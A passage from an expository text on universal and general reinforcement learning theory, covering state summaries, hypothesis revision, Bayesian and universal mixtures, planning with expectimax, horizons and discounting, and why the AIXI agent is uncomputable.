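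A deterministic agent with m states must then return to an earlier state within m steps and repeat the same cycle of actions. If the cycle contains no 0, the agent misses the next cell that requires one. If it contains a 0, the agent can't take the action 1 more than m − 1 times in a row, but the required runs of 1s keep getting longer. Whatever the value of m, the agent eventually makes a mistake, because it would have to count its steps without limit and its memory is finite.

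The loss may still be tiny. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. When γ is 0.9, perfect play in this game is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that can count to 50 loses only about 0.01, because it makes its first mistake so late. In Sinha and Mahajan's version with colours, by contrast, a deterministic agent that acts only on the current colour earns at most 4.0.

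They also give a general bound for imperfect summaries. Let ε be the error in the predicted reward and δ the error in the predicted probabilities of the next summary. The policy that the agent calculates from the summary loses at most

2/(1 − γ) · (ε + γδρ),

where ρ measures how much the calculated value varies from one summary to another. For one common way of measuring δ, ρ is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. If γ is 0.9, both errors are 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, ρ is at most 5 and the bound is 1.1 out of a possible 10. Small errors can therefore leave a fairly weak guarantee, because they may add up over many steps.

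### Choosing a summary

In feature reinforcement learning, Hutter's approach to this problem, the agent uses its experience to choose among possible maps φ from histories to states. The original aim was to find a map under which the states form a small MDP. This requires that histories mapped to the same state have the same probabilities for the next state and reward after each action. Hutter proves that the optimal policy of such an MDP is also optimal for the original environment.

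His 2014 paper shows that this requirement is stricter than necessary. Let Q*(h, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a after history h and acts optimally from then on. Suppose that, for every action, these values differ by at most ε between histories with the same label. Then the agent can find its policy by treating the labels as the states of an MDP, with probabilities averaged over the histories that share each label, and it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected discounted reward, even if the labels themselves don't form an MDP.

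Hutter gives an example with four observations and two labels, in which two observations share a label but behave differently. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, one brings a reward of 1/6 and leads to either label with probability 1/2, while the other brings no reward but always leads to the better label. The label alone therefore doesn't determine the reward or the probabilities of the next label. But the agent loses nothing by merging the two observations, because both are worth 2/3. The first one's reward exactly makes up for its lower chance of reaching the better label.

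Merging histories that share the same best action can still lead an agent to choose a worse one. Hutter shows this with two situations and an agent that cares only about the next reward. Action α earns 1/6 in situation 0 and 1 in situation 1, and always leads to situation 0. Action β earns 0 in situation 0 and 1/2 in situation 1, and leads to either situation with equal probability. So α is better in both. But suppose the agent merges the situations and measures each action's average reward while repeating it. α averages 1/6, because the agent is always in situation 0, while β averages 1/4, because the agent spends half its time in situation 1. The agent therefore chooses β, the worse action.

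If the agent gives the same label to all histories with nearly equal Q* values, it needs only finitely many labels in any environment. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of ε′, Hutter shows that the number of labels is at most

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^(number of actions).

With two actions, a γ of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the bound is 9 million. With four actions it is about 8 × 10^13. It doesn't depend on how many observations there are or how far back their effects reach.

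Even with a finite set of labels, an agent may still need more than a finite memory to assign them. In the row of cells, two labels are enough, one for "the right action is 0" and one for "the right action is 1", but the agent has to count its steps to know which applies. Hutter's φ may use the entire history to assign each label, whereas U has only the previous state and the new percept.

Hutter acknowledges that the construction is also circular, since an agent that knew Q* could simply take the action with the highest value. He argues that the result is still useful as a guide to learning. If the collection contains a map that approximately preserves Q*, an agent looking for it doesn't need to check whether the labels form an MDP. He only sketches how the agent might find that map from limited experience.

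Hutter also leaves open whether histories can be merged with little loss when they have the same best action and nearly the same value under optimal play. He proves that nothing is lost if the values are exactly equal, but he has no bound on the loss if they are only close. With such a bound, the number of labels could grow in proportion to the number of actions instead of exponentially. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, Majeed (2021) investigates such questions experimentally. He also studies agents that split each action into a series of two-way choices, which is relevant because the number of actions is the exponent in Hutter's bound.

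An agent that learns from labels faces a related difficulty. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates future reward for each pair of state and action and adjusts its estimates after every step. Sinha and Mahajan report that the estimates converge even when the agent's state is an imperfect summary, provided the agent behaves in a fixed way and keeps trying every pair. But unlike in an MDP, the values they converge to depend on how the agent behaved while learning. This is because each label covers several situations, and the agent's behaviour determines how often it meets each of them.

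## Hypotheses about the environment and how they change

An agent's state can hold a hypothesis about the environment as well as a summary of the past. In the literature, "hypothesis" can mean either a rule that classifies observations or a complete theory of what the environment will do.

A rule h tells the agent how to respond to an observation. A mushroom picker's rule might be "a red cap with white spots means poisonous". Železný writes the agent's choice as

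a_t = π(h_t, o_t)

and treats π as a fixed interpreter that applies the current rule to the current observation. If h_t is a logical formula, π checks whether the observation satisfies it. If h_t is a program, π is the computer that runs it. Learning changes h_t and leaves π alone.

A candidate environment ν gives the probability of every possible next percept after every history. For the mushroom picker, ν would include how often each kind of mushroom turns up, whether rain makes it more common, and what happens to someone who eats it. Rathmanner and Hutter treat "model", "environment" and "hypothesis" as synonyms for this concept. The picker's rule covers much less. It does not predict which mushroom comes next, and many candidate environments are compatible with it. Because ν does not specify which action to take, an agent that has one still has to plan.

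With either kind of hypothesis, an agent can keep one and revise it after an error, keep all those it has not yet refuted, or give every hypothesis a weight.

### One hypothesis, revised after an error

In Železný's classification tasks, the reward for a guess arrives together with the next observation. The agent must therefore have stored the previous observation if it wants to correct the rule that misjudged it. Its state is the pair (o_t, h_t), and the update is

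U((o_{t−1}, h_{t−1}), (o_t, r_t)) = (o_t, h_t).

If the reward r_t shows that the guess was right, h_t is the same as h_{t−1}. Otherwise the agent works out a new rule from h_{t−1}, o_{t−1} and r_t. Classification learners differ in how they do this.

With any list of deterministic hypotheses, an agent can use the first one until it makes an error, then cross it off and move to the next. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) describes this method for predicting sequences. If the true hypothesis is number m on the list, the agent makes at most m − 1 errors, because each error removes a false hypothesis ahead of the true one.

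An agent that tries its hypotheses in order can make 99 errors when the 100th is true. Suppose hypothesis i is the sequence of i ones followed by zeros forever. The agent expects the first zero after one 1, then after two, and so on up to 99, and is wrong each time.

The limit applies to the number of errors, not to how long the agent takes to make them. If hypothesis i had 10^i ones instead of i, the last error would come after more than 10^99 steps. Until then, the agent might predict correctly for long stretches with a false hypothesis, with no sign that another error was coming.

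### All the hypotheses not yet refuted

Instead of using up its hypotheses one by one, the agent can test them all on every percept. For candidate environments, the update is

M_t = { ν in M_{t−1} : ν(x_t | history) > 0 },

where M_t is the set of candidates that have survived up to step t. For classification rules, the agent keeps those that give the right class for the last observation. Železný calls the surviving set the version space.

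The remaining hypotheses usually disagree about what comes next, so the agent predicts by majority vote. When two answers are possible and the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong, and the agent removes them. With 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, the agent makes at most 9 errors, because a tenth halving would leave less than one hypothesis. If it instead followed one hypothesis at a time until that hypothesis failed, it could make 999 errors.

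The agent needs more memory to do this. Ten bits are enough to record which of 1,000 hypotheses is in use, but recording which of them survive generally takes 1,000 bits, one per hypothesis. In an older version of his text, Železný warns that the storage can be prohibitive.

As Rathmanner and Hutter note, Epicurus advised people never to discard a theory that fits the observations, whereas Occam's razor keeps only the simplest.

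A plain majority vote fails when the list is infinite, because infinitely many hypotheses may support each answer. Hutter solves this by giving the hypotheses unequal votes that add up to no more than 1. For example, hypothesis i can have a vote of 1/(i + 1)². When there are two possible answers, each error removes at least half of the remaining votes, but the true hypothesis always keeps its own. If the true hypothesis is number one million on the list, its vote is about 10^(−12), and the total can be halved at most 39 times without falling below that. So the agent makes at most 39 errors, while the agent that works down the list could make 999,999.

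### Weights and the mixture

A fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails, so no observation ever refutes it. An agent whose hypotheses involve chance therefore has to ask how well each one fits. It begins with a weight w_ν for each candidate and changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new w_ν = old w_ν · ν(x_t | history) / ξ(x_t | history).

The denominator is the mixture's prediction,

ξ(x_t | history) = Σ over ν of old w_ν · ν(x_t | history).

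The history includes the agent's actions, but the probability that the agent would choose them cancels out because it is the same whichever candidate is true.

Suppose an agent repeats one action and each percept is 0 or 1. It considers three environments: "always 1" with weight 1/2, "fair coin" with weight 1/4, and "alternates, starting with 1" with weight 1/4. The agent then receives the percepts 1, 1, 1.

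| Percepts so far | Always 1 | Fair coin | Alternates | Probability that the next percept is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.643 |
| 1, 1 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.944 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0 | 0.971 |

The last row comes from multiplying each starting weight by the probability of the whole sequence under that hypothesis. The products are 1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 1/8 and 0, which add up to 17/32. Dividing each product by this total gives 0.941, 0.059 and 0. The next percept is then 1 with probability 0.941 + 0.059 × 1/2 = 0.971.

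The first 1 supports the hypothesis "always 1", but it also makes another 1 less probable. This is because it supports the hypothesis "alternates" just as strongly, and "alternates" now predicts a 0.

An agent with limited memory may benefit from dropping candidates that are implausible but not ruled out. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) defines an agent that ignores any candidate that gives the history less than z times the highest probability any candidate gives it. With z = 0.01, the agent ignores the fair coin after seven 1s, since (1/2)^7 is about 0.008. The agent applies the test to the whole history each time, so the fair coin returns if the eighth percept is a 0.

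The true environment's starting weight limits how badly the mixture can predict. If "always 1" is true, it contributes 1/2 to the mixture's probability for the sequence, however long the sequence gets. The product of the probabilities the mixture gives to successive percepts therefore never falls below 1/2. On a logarithmic scale, this is a total loss of at most 1 bit over the agent's whole life. In general, if the true environment μ has starting weight w_μ, the mixture loses at most log₂(1/w_μ) bits more than an agent that knew μ from the start.

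This limit concerns only the percepts the agent actually receives. The agent in the example always takes the same action, so it learns nothing about the others. If two candidates differ only in how they respond to an action the agent never takes, their relative weights never change.

Even if an observer takes no actions, its weights may not converge on the true hypothesis. Hutter notes that this happens when another hypothesis becomes indistinguishable from the true one in the long run. The two then make nearly the same predictions, so the observer loses little by not knowing which is true.

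### The universal class

Bayes' rule does not determine which candidates to include or how to weight them. A larger class is more likely to contain the true environment, so an obvious choice is every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Hutter points out that this class covers all of today's valid theories of physics.

However, no program can list exactly these environments. The same problem arises even for the endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can compute. If some program could list exactly those sequences, another program could print the opposite of the first symbol of the first sequence, then the opposite of the second symbol of the second sequence, and so on. This would produce a computable sequence that differs from every sequence on the list.

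Leonid Levin avoided the problem by making the class slightly larger, requiring only that the probabilities be lower semicomputable. This means a program can print rising estimates that approach each probability from below, though there may be no way to tell how close they are. A program can list all of these functions by running every possible estimating program side by side and ignoring any estimate that would push the probabilities above their permitted total. The argument about opposite symbols no longer works, because a program that waits for the hundredth symbol of the hundredth sequence may wait forever.

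The drawback is that the class now includes semimeasures, which can lose probability from one step to the next. When the agent acts, each member must also satisfy the chronological condition that no percept depends on a later action.

Each environment in this class gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and the universal mixture is

ξ_U(x_1 … x_t ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1}) = Σ over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x_1 … x_t ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1}).

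For the weights to have a finite total, the programs that define K must mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. An endless string of random bits then begins with at most one program, so the weights add up to at most 1. The total may be less than 1, but only the ratios between weights affect the predictions.

Hutter also relates an environment's weight to its position in the list. For most positions i, the weight lies roughly between 1/i and 1/(i · (log₂ i)²). Near position one million, it is typically between one in a million and one in 400 million. Positions with a short description get much more weight. An example is position 2^1000, which a program can state in a few symbols.

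Unlike most mixtures, ξ_U is a member of the class it mixes over. The mixture in the three-candidate example was not, since it gave the first 1 a probability of 0.875 and none of the candidates did. The universal mixture is lower semicomputable, so it appears somewhere on the list.

The weights also give reasonable limits on error. For a deterministic sequence that a 100-bit program can print, the probabilities that the universal method gives to wrong symbols add up to at most 100 over the whole infinite sequence. Hutter adds that no other choice of weights gives significantly better limits. In most environments, a number of errors proportional to the environment's complexity is unavoidable.

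### The same mixture as a sum over programs

The universal mixture has another form, which is Solomonoff's M with the agent's actions as an extra input to each program p:

M(x_1 … x_t ‖ a_1 … a_{t−1}) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all p for which U(p, a_1 … a_{t−1}) begins with x_1 … x_t.

In this sum, U is the universal machine, not the update of the agent's state. The sum counts only the part of the program that the machine has read by the time it prints x_t. The two forms agree up to a constant factor that does not depend on the percepts, so their total logarithmic losses differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

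The sum over programs can account for chance even though each program is deterministic. The randomness lies in the unknown rest of the program instead of in the environment's rules. Suppose a short program of c bits copies whatever bits follow it. To print a particular string of n random bits, the machine has to read c + n bits, so this program and its continuation contribute 2^(−c) · 2^(−n). A fair coin with weight 2^(−c) would contribute exactly the same amount to ξ_U.

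The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats any other on average when all sequences are equally probable. Suppose an observer gives the same weight to all eight sequences of three bits. After 1, 1, only 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1 are still possible, and they still have equal weights, so the observer has learned nothing about the third bit. Hutter's universal learning method also starts from uniformly random bits, but it gets around the theorems by running those bits through a universal machine. Regular outputs are then more probable than irregular ones, because more of the random bit strings begin with a program that prints them.

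Changing the universal machine changes the weights. Suppose that in the three-candidate example the program for "always 1" is ten bits longer on another machine, so its relative weight is 1/2048 instead of 1/2. After 1, 1, 1 the agent gives "always 1" a weight of 0.015 and another 1 a probability of only 0.508. It needs thirteen 1s, ten more than before, to raise the weight of "always 1" to 0.941. Each extra bit takes one more observation to overcome, because each 1 halves the fair coin's weight relative to "always 1".

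An agent has to act while it waits for those ten observations, and one of its actions may do permanent damage. In their 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter say that a universal prior only partly removes the arbitrariness of starting beliefs, and that no prior can be fully objective.

### Prior knowledge

Železný distinguishes three places where a designer can put prior knowledge. The choice of which hypotheses the agent can represent is a hard bias. The choice of update rule is a soft bias, since it affects which of those hypotheses the agent adopts. The agent's starting state contains background knowledge.

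A robot vacuum cleaner may have a set of maps it can represent, a rule for changing its map, and a map to start with. If it can only represent maps whose walls never move, it cannot learn that a door opens and closes, however often it passes through. If it can represent doors but changes its map only after repeated observations contradict it, it will learn about them slowly. If the owner uploads a floor plan, the robot doesn't have to discover every wall by bumping into it.

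In a Bayesian agent, the starting weights express a preference that experience can overturn, unless a weight is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies each old weight by a factor, so a weight of zero stays at zero, which has the same effect as leaving the hypothesis out. A designer can supply knowledge through the starting weights or as earlier experience. For example, an agent that starts with the weights 0.941, 0.059 and 0 behaves like one that started with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and has already seen three 1s.

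A designer who knows little about the environment would want a class of hypotheses large enough to contain the truth, but Železný points out that a larger class also raises the limit on the number of errors. Suppose each observation consists of ten yes-or-no features. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible observations and therefore 2^1024 rules for sorting them into two classes. An agent that admits all these rules and follows the majority vote is guaranteed to make at most 1,024 errors, or one for every possible observation. The limit is this high because half of the surviving rules put any new observation in one class and half in the other, so the agent can only memorize the classes of observations it has already seen.

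### When the truth is outside the class

If none of an agent's deterministic hypotheses is true, the agent may eventually refute them all and so detect that something is wrong, but hypotheses that involve chance can fail without any such sign.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the rate is 50% or that it is 80%, and gives them equal weight at first. After 100 tosses with 70 heads, the odds in favour of 80% are about 224 to 1, and they tend to keep growing with more tosses. The agent becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis because it is the closer of the two to the truth.

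If the true rate had been about 66.1%, neither candidate would have had a lasting advantage, and the agent would have swung forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

The true environment does not always have to be among the candidates, however. Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 article uses a weaker condition called dominance, under which the mixture gives every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. Suppose an environment tosses a hidden coin before the first step and then behaves either like "always 1" or like a fair coin. This environment is not one of the three candidates in the earlier example, but the mixture gives every history at least half its true probability, so the agent loses at most 1 bit. The coin with a 70% rate does not meet the condition, because even the better candidate loses about 0.04 bits per toss and the total grows without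 limit. When dominance holds, the article recommends keeping every candidate, since removing any would only weaken the guarantees.

Hutter thinks it unlikely that the true environment lies outside the universal class. No program could simulate a physical system outside the class, so finding one would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. But no computer can compute the universal mixture, so an agent that runs on a computer must use fewer hypotheses.

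### Agents that generate hypotheses as they go

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has also applied the objection that nobody can consider every hypothesis to science, questioning whether scientists are rational when they believe a theory only because they have not thought of a better one. In *Learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) reply with an agent that works on a small set of explicit hypotheses while a random process adds new ones. This process stands in for a distribution over all possible hypotheses, which the agent never has to write down.

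The hypotheses in the 2013 paper are laws, which predict some features of the next percept from the history and the action, and may leave the others open. In one example, an office worker who walks to the kitchen always reaches the coffee machine, but the machine is crowded only with some probability, which is lower after five on a Friday. The agent treats its expectations about crowds as correlations, separate from the laws. It can therefore discard a law after a single failure, as in the deterministic case, without assuming that everything in the world is predictable.

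The chance that the process suggests a new law τ is

P(τ suggested) = 2^(−K(τ | earlier laws)) · P(τ true | history).

The first factor uses the length of the shortest program that prints τ given the laws already suggested. Suppose a law takes 40 bits to state from scratch but only 8 as a variation on an earlier one. Once the earlier law is available, this factor is 2^32 (about four billion) times larger. The second factor keeps the process from suggesting every easy variation. If the earlier law says that pressing a switch turns on a lamp, the variation "pressing the switch turns on the radio" is easy to think of but unlikely to enter the set if the lamp has come on every time.

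Working with laws also lowers the maximum number of errors. Suppose there are 20 features and two competing laws for each. The 40 laws can combine into 2^20, or about a million, complete environments. When a prediction from the agent's current environment is wrong, at least one of that environment's laws must be false, and the agent discards that law. The agent can therefore be wrong at most 40 times, whereas discarding one environment at a time could take about a million errors.

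It seems suspicious to support a new hypothesis with facts that people already knew when they invented it. An agent that starts with every hypothesis never faces this problem. In the 2013 paper, the process uses old evidence to determine whether to suggest a law. Grace Solomonoff, writing about Ray Solomonoff's theory, likewise says that people can weigh a new hypothesis when they find it and add it to the others.

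In the three-candidate example, suppose someone thinks of a new hypothesis, a coin with a 90% chance of 1, only after the agent has seen 1, 1, 1, and gives it a starting weight of 1/8 on the same scale as the others. Its probability for the three 1s is 0.9³ = 0.729, so its weight before rescaling is 0.125 × 0.729 = 0.091, compared with 0.5 for "always 1" and 0.031 for the fair coin. After rescaling, its weight is 0.15. The weights are the same as if the new hypothesis had been included from the start, but the agent can calculate them only if it has kept enough of its history.

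Sunehag and Hutter concede that scientists are not rational in the strict Bayesian sense, since they work with only a subset of the alternatives. They defend a weaker standard, under which a hypothesis should be more likely to appear when the evidence favours it, people should judge it by the evidence once it appears, and they should choose experiments that eventually expose false hypotheses. Under this standard, a useful but false theory can survive for a long time, until someone thinks of a better one. They connect this with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific paradigms.

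In their 2015 article, Sunehag and Hutter also consider an agent that starts with a finite set of environments and gradually adds the rest of an infinite list. Their bounds on the agent's errors depend on how fast it adds environments. Adding them slowly may leave the agent without the true one for a long time, while adding them quickly gives it more false ones to refute.

The 2013 proposal handles the objection about memory better than the one about computation. The agent needs to store only a few laws, but no program can calculate K(τ | earlier laws) in general, for the same reason that none can calculate K. Sunehag and Hutter present their formula as an ideal and suggest that evolutionary algorithms or programs that search for logical rules could replace it. However, a substitute might never propose the true law, and the limit on errors would then no longer apply. Sunehag and Hutter also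 assume that the agent already has suitable features for stating its laws, which they admit is unrealistic. When a law fails, the features may be at fault, so the agent has to decide whether to discard the law or redefine its terms.

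## How the agent chooses its actions

To choose between actions, an agent needs to compare the futures that could follow them. In the universal agent model, it compares these futures by their rewards.

### Reward, horizon and value

Suppose the exchange ends at step m, the horizon. After the percept x_t, the agent can still influence the rewards from r_{t+1} to r_m, so it tries to make their sum as large as possible. If the exchange has no last step, the agent can use the discounted sum instead:

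r_{t+1} + γ · r_{t+2} + γ² · r_{t+3} + …

This sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1.

The value of a policy π in an environment ν is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent has a given history and follows π from then on. For a fixed horizon,

V^π_ν(x_1 a_1 … x_t) = Σ over x_{t+1} … x_m of (r_{t+1} + … + r_m) · ν(x_{t+1} … x_m | x_1 … x_t ‖ a_1 … a_{m−1}),

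where π supplies the actions from a_t onwards.

In the coin game with fair coins, the policy of always guessing one head earns an average of 1/2 per round. Its value is 5 with ten rounds left, compared with 2.5 for always guessing zero heads. In an endless game with γ = 0.9, its value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9), which is also 5. If both coins have two heads, its value is 0.

### Planning backwards from the last step

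Even over ten steps, there are far too many policies to compare one by one. But there are far fewer histories, and the agent can find the best policy by working backwards through them.

The last action that matters is a_{m−1}, which affects only r_m. The agent should choose whichever action gives the highest expected r_m. One step earlier, it already knows what it would do after each possible percept and how much reward it could then expect. It adds that amount to the next reward, averages over the percepts, and picks the action with the highest result. Let V*_ν(h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve after the history h. Then

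V*_ν(h) = max over a of Σ over x of ν(x | h a) · [r + V*_ν(h a x)],

where r is the reward in the percept x, and V*_ν is 0 at step m. With discounting, γ multiplies the second term in the brackets. The rule takes a maximum over actions, because the agent chooses them, and an average over percepts, because it does not. Computer scientists call this method expectimax.

Hutter illustrates the need to look ahead with a series of chess games in which the only reward is a 1 for each win. An agent that maximizes only the next reward has no reason to prefer one move to another until it can win immediately. It would still play very badly if it were also rewarded for capturing pieces, since it would take a pawn even if doing so lost its queen a move later.

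Given unlimited computing power, an agent following the rule would play chess perfectly. The rule would not be enough for driving a car, because nobody can write down the probabilities of everything that happens in traffic.

### Planning with an unknown environment

An agent that does not know μ can use the mixture ξ instead. The value of a fixed policy under ξ is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the agent's current belief in each. The planning rule stays the same, but the actions it selects now depend on what the agent expects to learn.

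Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.6. Button B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. With one press left, A is better because B's expected reward is only 0.5. The table shows the best plans with two presses left.

| First press | Payment | Best second press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | A | 1.2 |
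| B, if it pays | 1 | B | 2.0 |
| B, if it does not pay | 0 | A | 0.6 |

Starting with B gives an expected total reward of (2.0 + 0.6)/2 = 1.3, which is more than 1.2. The first press of B yields 0.1 less than A on average, but it gives the agent an even chance of discovering that B yields 0.4 more than A, which adds 0.2 on average to the second press.

The agent needs no separate instruction to explore. If B pays once, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it will pay again from 1/2 to 1, and the planning rule takes this into account when it evaluates the first press. To do so, the rule has to alternate maxima and averages. If the agent had to commit to both presses in advance, its best expected total would be 1.2, from pressing A twice. If someone told it beforehand whether B pays, its expected total would be (2.0 + 1.2)/2 = 1.6.

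Information is worth more when there is more time to use it. With n presses left, trying B first is worth 0.8n − 0.3, and pressing A every time is worth 0.6n. For ten presses, the values are 7.7 and 6. With ten presses left, the agent would try B even if B had only a 14% chance of giving a reward. In an endless game with discount factor γ and even odds, the agent tries B if γ is greater than 1/3.

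### When the best immediate action is enough

In the planning rule, an action affects the next reward and the value of what follows. If the value of what follows is the same for every action, the agent can ignore it and maximize the next reward. This happens when its actions affect neither later percepts nor what it learns.

Suppose the agent could see, after each press, the reward each button would have given. Pressing A first would be worth 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and pressing B first would be worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The agent would learn about B either way, so it should press A first, which has the higher expected immediate reward.

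In another example, the agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Since there are only two possibilities, the agent can infer the true bit from the reward, whatever it guessed. Hutter shows that an agent that knows μ loses nothing by maximizing only the next reward, however distant the horizon. If there were ten possible symbols, a wrong guess would rule out only one of them, and what the agent learned would depend on its guess.

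The argument is harder to make for the universal mixture, even when the agent is predicting bits. A right guess of 1 and a wrong guess of 0 both show that the bit was 1, but they can change the weights of the programs in the mixture differently, because those programs take the guesses as input. Hutter expects the agent to behave much like an ordinary predictor, but considers this hard to prove.

In an intermediate case, the environment consists of independent episodes, such as separate chess games against an opponent whose strategy the agent knows. The agent then only has to plan to the end of the current game. If it does not know the strategy, the games are no longer independent from its point of view, because it may be worth losing one game to discover a weakness it can exploit in later ones.

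### The AIXI equation

AIXI is the agent that plans with the universal mixture. With the planning rule written out in full and the mixture written as a sum over programs, its action is

a_t = arg max over a_t of Σ over x_{t+1} of max over a_{t+1} of Σ over x_{t+2} of … max over a_{m−1} of Σ over x_m of

(r_{t+1} + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all p for which U(p, a_1 … a_{m−1}) begins with x_1 … x_m.

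The table explains the parts from left to right.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| arg max over a_t | Take the action that makes everything to the right largest; in a tie, any of the best actions will do |
| Σ over x_{t+1} | Add up the results for every percept that could come next |
| max over a_{t+1} | For each of those percepts, assume the best following action |
| … max over a_{m−1} of Σ over x_m | Continue in the same way up to the horizon m |
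| r_{t+1} + … + r_m | The total reward in one possible future |
| p | A program that could be the environment |
| U(p, a_1 … a_{m−1}) begins with x_1 … x_m | Given the actions, p prints all the percepts received so far and then the percepts of this possible future |
| 2^(−length(p)) | The weight of p |

The condition on p replaces an explicit use of Bayes' rule by removing from the sum every program that fails to print the percepts the agent has received. Dividing the remaining weights by their total would turn them into probabilities. Hutter omits this step because it would divide the result for every action by the same number.

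*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind AIXI: the environment is computable, the agent starts from the universal prior, and someone has specified a horizon or a way of discounting. AIXI then achieves the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments. This does not guarantee good results in the one environment it faces. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally.

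### How far ahead to plan

Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. A fixed horizon is right for an agent with a known lifetime. But the lifetime is rarely known in advance, because people often decide how long to run an agent based on how well it does.

The agent could instead always look the same number of steps ahead, but its plan may change from one step to the next. Suppose it can collect a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 now and grows by 0.01 at each step. An agent that always considers the next two rewards plans to wait one step and then collect. At the next step it again plans to wait, so it never collects the prize. An agent that discounts rewards with γ = 0.9 would collect immediately, because 1 is more than 0.9 × 1.01.

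Discounting by a constant γ is appropriate if the agent survives each step with probability γ. It also keeps planning manageable. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 44 steps away make up less than 1% of the highest possible total. But someone still has to choose γ, which sets a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 extends the time scale from 10 steps to 100.

Hutter also considers discounts that let the agent look further ahead as it gets older. If the reward at step k has weight 1/k², an agent at step 100 gives a reward at step 141 half the weight of an immediate one, and an agent at step 1,000 does the same for a reward at step 1,414. He compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. He prefers the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. With this weight, the effective horizon grows faster than any computable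 function.

Letting the lifetime m go to infinity without discounting can fail, as an example from Hutter shows. An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday. It gets no reward while working and a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100, which earns 100. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would earn only about 73. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first. An immortal agent can always gain by postponing the holiday, so it works forever and earns nothing, even if it knows the environment perfectly.

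Maximizing the average reward per step does not solve the problem either, because an agent could waste its first million steps without changing its long-run average.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable no matter which universal machine defines its weights. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* using the environment described earlier, which contains a copy of the agent's policy and gives no reward until the agent deviates from it.

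Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then compute an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 at every step after it first does anything else. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI always follows its own policy, so it keeps receiving 0 and in time learns to expect this. If we scale values so that a reward of 1 at every remaining step is worth 1, the value it expects eventually falls below w. But the environment has correctly predicted every percept, so its weight is still at least w, and any other action is therefore worth at least w. This contradicts the definition of AIXI, which always chooses an action with the highest expected value, so no program can compute its actions.

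The theorem rules out any program that works for every lifetime m. For a given m, some program produces the right actions, because there are only finitely many policies for m steps and a program can contain the best one.

Leike and Hutter then ask whether a computer could at least approximate AIXI. They look for an agent that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that get closer and closer to the right answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes the precision as "arbitrary but unknown", since there may be no way to tell how close the current estimate is. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent that isn't limit-computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

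Ties are one obstacle. If a program's estimates for two actions are 0.5001 and 0.4999 and keep getting closer, it may never establish whether the actions are exactly equal. An agent that accepts a loss of up to a small ε avoids this problem, because it can take either action. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink over time, so the agent loses very little.

The table gives upper bounds on how hard it is to find the agent's actions. Level 0 means an ordinary computer can find them, and level 1 means they are limit-computable. An imaginary machine at level 1 could decide whether any ordinary program halts, and a machine at each higher level could decide whether any machine one level below halts.

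| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows an environment that never ends | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with discounting, counting only futures that never end | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with discounting, counting every reward | 2 | 1 |

### Environments that may end

The last two rows differ because the universal mixture is a semimeasure. We can think of the probability it loses at each step as belonging to environments that end.

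The AIXI equation above includes only programs that print percepts through step m. If an environment ends sooner, the equation leaves out even the rewards the agent received before the end. As m goes to infinity, only futures that never end count. The earlier planning rule weights each reward by the probability that the environment lasts long enough to give it. The two methods agree if the environment is certain to continue, but otherwise they can lead to different actions.

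Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and then the environment continues forever with no further rewards. An agent that counts rewards only if the environment never ends assigns α a value of 0, so it chooses β. An agent that counts every reward chooses α and receives a hundred times as much.

Leike and Hutter leave open whether it is reasonable to think that an environment might end. They recommend counting every reward, even in futures that end, because this makes the agent easier to approximate. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can then only add to the total, so a program can approach the sum from below. If only endless futures count, a future that looks good for a million steps may be worth nothing because it ends at the next step. For some universal machines, even a near-optimal agent that counts only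 endless futures is not limit-computable.

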